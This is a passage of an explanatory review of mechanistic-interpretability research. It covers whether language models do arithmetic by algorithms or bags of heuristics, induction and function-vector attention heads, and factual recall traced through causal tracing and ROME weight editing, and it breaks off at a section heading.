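# Heuristics or Algorithms? What Circuit Studies Have Found Inside Language Models

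## The question and the tools for reading a network's computation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "36+59=", a reasonably good one predicts 95. Mechanistic interpretability studies how networks produce such answers. Researchers record the activity inside a network, change parts of that activity, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. A recurring question is whether networks solve problems by general procedures or by combining many narrow rules.

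### Three ways to get 95

The network could have memorized the answer, meaning that it stored the answer to each input separately, so that "36+59" leads to 95 the way a name leads to a phone number. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on recovering training text from models, points out that a model can't have memorized something it never saw in training, unless it saw a near-duplicate. A network with billions of adjustable weights could plausibly store small sums, since two numbers from 0 to 99 make only 10,000 pairs. But whole numbers that add up to 1,000 or less make about half a million pairs, for addition alone, and many of those sums may never have appeared in the training text.

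The network could instead run an algorithm, a procedure with a short description that reaches the right answer by the same steps for every input in its domain. School addition is an example. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The same instructions work for 4,871+2,659.

The remaining possibility is a collection of heuristics. A heuristic is a narrow rule that applies to some inputs and raises or lowers the score of some answers, without determining the answer alone. Suppose one rule responds to "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" and favours everything from 88 to 97, while another responds to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and favours everything that ends in 5. Each rule leaves at least ten candidates, but only 95 satisfies both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced something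 close to this pair of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the term "bag of heuristics" for many independent heuristics that produce the answer through their summed effects, and they place it somewhere between memorization and a robust algorithm.

The boundaries between the three terms are not sharp. For example, the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 is an entry in the table of one-digit sums, and school addition relies on the same memorized table. So the terms describe how the parts of a computation fit together more than what those parts are.

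The three explanations make different predictions. A network that only stores answers should fail on sums missing from its store, and its wrong answers need not be close. A network that runs an algorithm should do as well on new sums as on old ones. A bag of heuristics should handle new sums only as far as its rules reach, and its mistakes should be lopsided, with the right last digit and the wrong size, or the reverse. Errors alone seldom show which explanation is right, because a bag of heuristics gives 85 when its size rule is too weak, and school addition also gives 85 when someone forgets the carry.

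Damaging part of a network is more informative, because different kinds of computation fail in different ways. Removing one stored answer makes one sum go wrong and leaves neighbouring sums intact. Breaking the carrying step of an algorithm makes every sum that needs a carry go wrong. Removing one heuristic from a bag should cause a partial drop in accuracy across the inputs that the rule covers, since other rules still favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues saw such a drop when they silenced all the neurons belonging to one type of rule. Accuracy on the affected sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%.

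That experiment requires access to the inside of the network. Test scores cannot replace it because, as Millière and Buckner argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a record of inputs and outputs is not enough to identify the mechanism that connects them. This matters for AI safety because two models that behave identically in testing may run on very different computations, one robust and one brittle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) notes that the difference may surface only after deployment.

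### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "36+59=" is four tokens, and the 3 and 6 in 36 are not separate tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with single-digit tokens might do arithmetic differently, since the procedures people use depend on splitting numbers into digits.

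The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads from it and adds something back, so the vector at the end is a sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the token itself and each layer $\ell$ contributes one attention term and one MLP term.

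Attention heads make up the attention term. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. This is how information about 36 and 59 reaches the "=" position, where the network has to predict the answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of a layer) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Nikankin and colleagues adopt a 2021 account by Geva and colleagues that treats each neuron as a small key-value memory. The neuron's input weights define a pattern, and the neuron fires more strongly the better the residual stream matches that pattern. It then writes a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it fired. The MLP adds $\sum_n a_n v_n$, where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is its fixed vector. For instance, a neuron could fire when both numbers are odd and write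 a vector that makes even answers more likely.

A final matrix converts the last vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and an exponential function turns those scores into probabilities. Contributions to the logits add up (apart from a rescaling step) and the exponential then magnifies them, so this architecture can easily produce an answer by combining many small contributions. If ten neurons each raise the logit of 95 by 0.5 relative to that of 94, the odds of 95 against 94 go up by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

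Language models can fit many independent rules into one forward pass more easily than a long chain of dependent steps. A forward pass is the single run from input to next-token prediction, and it goes through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B, whether the question is easy or hard. A step that needs the result of an earlier step must come later in that sequence, while one layer can apply hundreds of independent rules in parallel. A model gets more steps only by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, as it does in a chain of thought. This is some reason to expect patchworks of rules inside a single pass, though 32 layers leave plenty of room for a short algorithm.

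### Finding out what information is present

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained separately from the network, that predicts a property from the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to choose among 1,000 possible answers. The probes recovered the correct result with high accuracy only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. This shows where the answer becomes available, but not how the network computes it.

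Even the claim that information is available needs care, because a probe may detect something correlated with its target instead. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may succeed mostly by identifying the word, which usually determines the category. A common safeguard, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, the original result means little. Complicated probes are riskier because they may compute a property that the network itself never computes. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives this as the usual reason for preferring linear ones. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a failed probe is also poor evidence that the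 information is absent. The network may encode it in a form that this kind of classifier cannot extract.

The larger problem is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it causally, and the residual stream carries much information that never shows up in the next-token prediction. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond was using the word.

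The logit lens, proposed in 2020 by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, needs no training. It applies the network's own final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the computation stopped there. This gives a ranking of tokens at every layer, so a researcher can watch a candidate such as 95 rise. Researchers also apply the lens to the fixed vector of a single neuron to list the tokens that the neuron promotes. The method assumes that intermediate vectors have the same format as final ones, which is not always true, particularly early in the network. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, but because the correction is trained to match the final output, it tends to skip the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. Both lenses share the basic limit of probes, which is that a token decoded at layer 20 may have no influence on what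 happens at layer 21.

### Finding out what the network uses

To establish use, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching they run the network on one prompt while replacing the activity of a single component with the activity it had on another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, run "226 − 68 =" (answer 158) after recording every component's activity on "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). They swap in the recorded activity of one attention head or MLP layer, and measure how far the output moves from the correct answer $r$ towards the other answer $r'$:

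$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} + \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}\right) - 1$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose the swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The ratio for 158 is 2 and the ratio for 38 is 5. Their average is 3.5, so the effect is 2.5. Most of this score comes from 38, which is still very unlikely after the swap, so the measure is better for ranking components than for estimating how much of the sum each one accounts for.

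The result also depends on the choice of second prompt. If both prompts are additions, a component that carries only the information "this is an addition" has the same activity in both, so patching it changes nothing even if the network relies on it heavily. A large effect shows that a component matters, but researchers still have to work out what it does.

Ablation is a blunter method that sets a component's activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average is gentler because it keeps whatever the prompts have in common. If performance collapses, the network depended on the component. If performance holds up, the component may still have contributed, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output. Ablation can also address the main weakness of probes, which can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. In amnesic probing, researchers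 take the direction a probe found, erase it from the residual stream, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Researchers call the subset of components that carries out a task its circuit. To check a proposed circuit they turn ablation around, silencing everything outside the circuit to see how much of the behaviour remains. Nikankin and colleagues score this as faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

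$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value with only the circuit $c$ intact, $NL(M)$ its value in the whole model, and $NL(\varnothing)$ its value with every component replaced by its average. If $NL(\varnothing)$ is 0.4, $NL(c)$ is 0.9 and $NL(M)$ is 1, faithfulness is $(0.9 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4)$, or about 0.83. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations.

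That number is high, but it is a ratio of scores, not the share of sums the circuit answers correctly. On any prompt where the circuit's $NL$ is below 1, another token has outscored the right one. Nikankin and colleagues also kept only prompts that the full model had answered correctly, so the figure doesn't cover sums the model gets wrong. Circuits for other behaviours usually do less well. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of a behaviour.

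### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, still unproven for large models, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons and so spread each property over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that stand for a recognizable property. They train a second network to express the activity as a combination of a few units from a very large set, then label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

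In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a method on this idea. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all of a model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is more readable than the original but does not behave quite like it. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test set left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were too easy for it.

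To study a particular prompt, researchers calculate the difference between the stand-in's output and the real MLP output at each point and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the final output matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. They also simplify the analysis, because one feature's direct effect on another is now linear, equal to the source feature's activity times a fixed weight. The total input to any feature is the sum of these effects.

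An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, input tokens, candidate outputs and error terms, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Error nodes represent what the method has failed to explain, and have no interpretation or incoming edges. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then group related features by hand.

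In one worked example, the 18-layer model is given the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and correctly continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features that promote the right letter in the right position. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which their method cannot explain because it freezes the attention weights.

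A graph is thus a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which one other symptom to check for. It answered visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct conditions whose features had also been active. The technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output. They also selected which cases to publish, and they got a satisfying account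 from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A single attribution graph can't establish whether a network uses heuristics or an algorithm, because the graph covers one prompt, while the claim that a network runs an algorithm covers every input in a domain. A graph for 36+59 could reflect a general procedure or a set of rules that happen to work together on that sum. Lindsey and colleagues therefore plot the activity of a single feature over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and Nikankin and colleagues do something similar for neurons. The plots show which inputs a component responds to, but people still have to sort the patterns into kinds. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by what a human could recognize, so a procedure that nobody thought to look for could be mistaken for a bag of rules.

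## Attention heads that copy patterns and carry tasks, 2021 to 2026

The first mechanism that researchers found to be simple, general and common to many language models is a copying rule. If the current token has appeared before, the rule predicts whatever followed it last time. The attention heads that carry out this rule are called induction heads.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers. A one-layer model of this kind amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus rules that make token C more likely if A appeared earlier and the current token is B. Each rule applies only to specific tokens, so the model is close to a patchwork of heuristics. Two-layer models also developed attention heads whose rule works for any tokens.

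At every position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$ (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

The head averages the values using these weights and writes the result at position $i$. So the queries and keys determine where the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

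Take the sequence "moss drum kite fern drum", and suppose that each word is one token. The induction circuit predicts "kite" as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "kite" now contains the information that "drum" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "drum" encodes "drum". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "kite" also encodes "drum". The two match, and attention concentrates on "kite".
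3. The induction head's value at "kite" encodes "kite", and its output raises the logit of "kite" as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because no earlier head has copied information about the preceding word to the position of "kite". In a two-layer model, the circuit follows the same steps whichever words appear, so it meets the definition of an algorithm for continuing a repeated sequence.

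Induction heads follow a copying rule that helps when text repeats, but it is not a general algorithm for predicting text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared models' predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after these heads formed. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The rule raises the score of whatever followed the earlier match, and the rest of the network has to outweigh it when the text doesn't repeat.

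Different wiring can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous "drum", and the induction head then attends to the next position. They therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit.

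### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning here means using earlier text to better predict later text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, where loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

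"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at position 500 than at position 50. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.) Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form them, showed no such jump.

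For small models, Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They altered the architecture so that a head's key could mix in the previous token, which meant an induction head no longer needed a head in an earlier layer. With this change, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the measured in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads clearly reduced it, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that these heads were the main mechanism, because the test can miss interactions between MLPs and heads.

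Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their evidence for these models is the coincidence in timing, sometimes based on only 15 snapshots of a training run, and the resemblance to small models. They suggest that the window may instead be when a network first learns to chain heads across layers, in which case induction heads could be one of many new mechanisms in a large model.

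Researchers also found individual heads with wider uses. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the copying test attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, and a few chosen heads can't show how much in-context learning comes from heads like these.

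### Vectors that carry a task

Many people use "in-context learning" more specifically to mean that a model continues the pattern in a few-shot prompt. Such a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new input, "clean →". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the activity in a model that encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

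They first averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in the average output of one head at a time. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

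Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task, $v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads.

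Researchers tested function vectors by adding them to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country-to-capital vector added, it continued with Amsterdam.

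The vector seems to select a task that later layers carry out, since adding it late in the network has little effect. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program. It also contains more than a list of likely answers. When they built a substitute for the antonym vector that matched its 100 most strongly promoted tokens, accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

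Adding and subtracting function vectors works for some tasks. One test added the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list to the vector for copying the last item, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model give the capital of the last country, and it did so 60% of the time. With ten examples, the same model was right 32% of the time. The equivalent sum for antonyms worked only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples.

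### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Induction heads and function vectors had become competing explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models. Seven came from Pythia, an open model family with many saved training checkpoints, and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The other five were Llama 2 7B and four sizes of GPT-2.

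Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in 12 models in two ways. The induction score is the share of attention a head gives to the correct earlier token when a string of 50 random tokens repeats, and the function-vector score comes from Todd and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

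In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each one's output with its average. They then tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, after scoring the heads on 26 other tasks. Accuracy fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads.

Because the two scores are correlated, the second of these effects could have come from heads that do both jobs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large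 drop.

The gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they mattered about equally. But function-vector scores show no clear relation to size. They were highest in two mid-sized Pythia models and low in both the smallest Pythia and Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that having large heads relative to the total parameter count may favour function vectors, in which case part of the pattern would come from model design.

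The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are scored on how well they restore correct answers in few-shot prompts, while induction heads are scored on where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing guards against heads that suit only the scoring tasks, but it doesn't remove this asymmetry. I still expect the result to hold in a more even test, because removing induction heads did so little damage.

 

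Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion largely because they used a different measure. When Yin and Steinhardt scored the damaged models by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters and induction heads mattered more, though the gap shrank as models grew. Researchers had used the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities, predicting the later tokens of a long passage and picking up a task from ten examples.

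Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads across eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Many of the eventual function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

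Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simple mechanism that helps some heads learn a more effective one, which then replaces it. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that the changing heads may do both jobs at once, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. The evidence against this is that removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still hurts accuracy badly. A direct test of the conjecture would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

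### Copying words and copying variables

Token-by-token copying works poorly for translation, where a three-token word may become a two-token word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their examples is "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a string of random tokens, then repeated the string and added "w". They then patched one head's output from just before the final "w" into a prompt whose first half contained unrelated tokens. If "ax" became more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since "ax" was two tokens ahead of the patched position.

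The heads that passed this test, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, attend to the end of a word, while token induction heads attend to its next token. Removing concept heads from Llama 2 7B reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense strings. With either set removed, the model could still copy lists of English words, because the other set can do that alone. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B but less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

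Concept heads and function-vector heads have separate roles in translation. When Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the word from the Spanish prompt, in Chinese. When they patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the word from the German prompt, but into English. The division is not perfect, because in both Llama models a single head scores highest on both concept copying and function vectors.

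Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of induction from words to variables. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern such as ABA, made from random tokens, and an incomplete third. For example, after "cup lamp cup" and "moss fern moss", "drum kite" should be followed by "drum". Associations between particular words don't help with this task, and the model got 95% right.

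Yang and colleagues propose that three sets of heads solve the task in sequence. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads connect the third item of each example to the earlier item that matches it, and record that item's place in the pattern. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the ends of the finished examples and predict which variable comes next, A or B. In later layers, retrieval heads fetch the token that variable stands for in the current example.

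To test this, they patched activity between prompts in which the same token played different roles, and the model's answer shifted as the account predicted. As they removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing other heads from the same layers had that effect only when almost none remained.

Heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.13 with their scores for ordinary induction, but at 0.82 with their function-vector scores. So, at least on this task, function-vector heads may do what induction heads do, but with roles in a pattern instead of tokens. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the algorithm is perfect. The supposed variables still carry some information about the particular tokens, and the evidence comes from one model and two simple patterns.

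### One vector per task, or several

A function vector that represented only a task should be the same however a prompt presents that task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

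Function vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly orthogonal directions when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by format. Steering the model with them showed that they carry language and format as well as the relation. When a prompt called for an antonym of "salty", the antonym vector from English examples made "sweet" much more likely. The vector from French examples promoted fragments of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket.

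Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in different formats. In each of the four models, the top 20 of these heads and the top 20 function-vector heads had between zero and four in common. Vectors from the new heads promoted "sweet" whichever format they came from, but their effects were generally smaller, and they did very little in prompts without examples.

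This qualifies the finding by Todd and colleagues that function vectors are portable. They had tested the vectors with different wording and punctuation around the examples, and in ordinary sentences, but not in multiple choice. The heads seem more portable than the vectors, because Opiełka and colleagues found the same function-vector heads when they patched activity from one format into another. These heads therefore operate across formats, but their output mixes the relation with the form of the answer.

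*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to come only from the key colons in a prompt, not from the tokens in between. The result held in Qwen3 models, but in Gemma 3 function vectors failed to induce tasks when the prompt had no examples. The choice of heads can also depend on how they are ranked. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts departs from what would be expected from ordinary text. On its language task, this list shared only two of ten heads with one made by the patching method.

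### Reusable parts inside a patchwork

Induction heads are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the patchwork view, which holds that a network contains only narrow rules, because their rule applies to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. But a general component can still be just one of many influences on a prediction. When a model predicts the next word of a novel, the induction head works as a heuristic, as the "Mrs Potter" example shows.

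How the parts are arranged is better evidence of whether a model uses heuristics or algorithms than how general the parts are. In the dual-route account, token heads and concept heads work in parallel, and ordinary English copying survives the loss of either. One would expect such overlapping, partly redundant routes in a patchwork of heuristics. In the symbolic account, each stage needs the output of the previous one, and the task fails when any stage is missing. That is much closer to an algorithm, even though the heads in the middle stage are largely the same ones that carry function vectors.

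It's also uncertain whether a head is the right unit to count. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a model's weights into smaller functional pieces and finds that the pieces in attention layers usually span several heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds several overlapping operations within a single head that helps a model keep track of people in a sentence. One of these operations responds to names such as "Susan" and "Kevin" and barely to words like "the". A head that looks general may therefore combine several narrower operations, and researchers who study one head at a time may miss a general operation that spans several.

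Selecting a task and carrying it out are separate steps, so function vectors don't show how the model produces its answer. The country-to-capital vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the link between the Netherlands and Amsterdam. That link has to come from elsewhere in the network, and the vector would work equally well whether the model retrieves the capital in a single lookup or assembles it from partial clues.

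## Recalling facts by adding up partial clues, 2021 to 2026

Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the open model Pythia-2.8b ranks "Italy" as the most likely next token, followed by "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands. These two wrong answers reflect the mechanism quite well, because the model recalls the fact by adding up partial clues. Researchers took several years to work out where a model stores links like the one between the Colosseum and Italy, and how such a link becomes an answer.

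### Neurons as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the view of an MLP neuron as a small key-value memory, which fires on a pattern and then writes a fixed vector, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, published in its final form in 2021. They studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 random neurons, they collected the 25 sentence openings that made it fire most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. Lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and upper layers to topics, such as television shows. A pattern needed to appear in only three of the 25 openings, a fairly low threshold, but the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the openings overall.

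The vectors that neurons write were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron promotes most matched the word following its strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it means few neurons behave like a stored answer.

A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron, so the prediction came from the sum of the neurons' outputs. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". This was already close to a patchwork of partial clues, but Geva and colleagues observed the network without altering it, so they could not tell which neurons a particular fact depends on.

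### Tracing a fact to the subject's last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for that dependence in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activity.
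2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but reset one internal state to its clean value, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

The effect of a state $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it restores:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

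Here $P_*$ is the probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting a single state, the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention.

The location is informative because a transformer processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of "Space Needle" cannot depend on the later words that specify which fact to recall. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle MLP layers identify the subject and write out its known properties, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

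They tested the idea by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as a table that maps keys to values, and changes one entry:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \quad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The key $k_*$ is the layer's typical neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle". The value $v_*$ is a vector chosen to make the model answer "Paris". $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps changes to other entries small, and $\Lambda$ is the correction the new entry requires. In a test on 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

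That success is limited evidence of where a fact is stored, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure. Hase and colleagues also showed in 2023 that editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing can change a fact. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took this result as a reason to study how models retrieve facts instead of where they store them, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. An edit may also override the old fact without removing it. Causal tracing still shows that the subject's last token matters, but it doesn't show that one layer holds the fact.

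### From the subject to the answer

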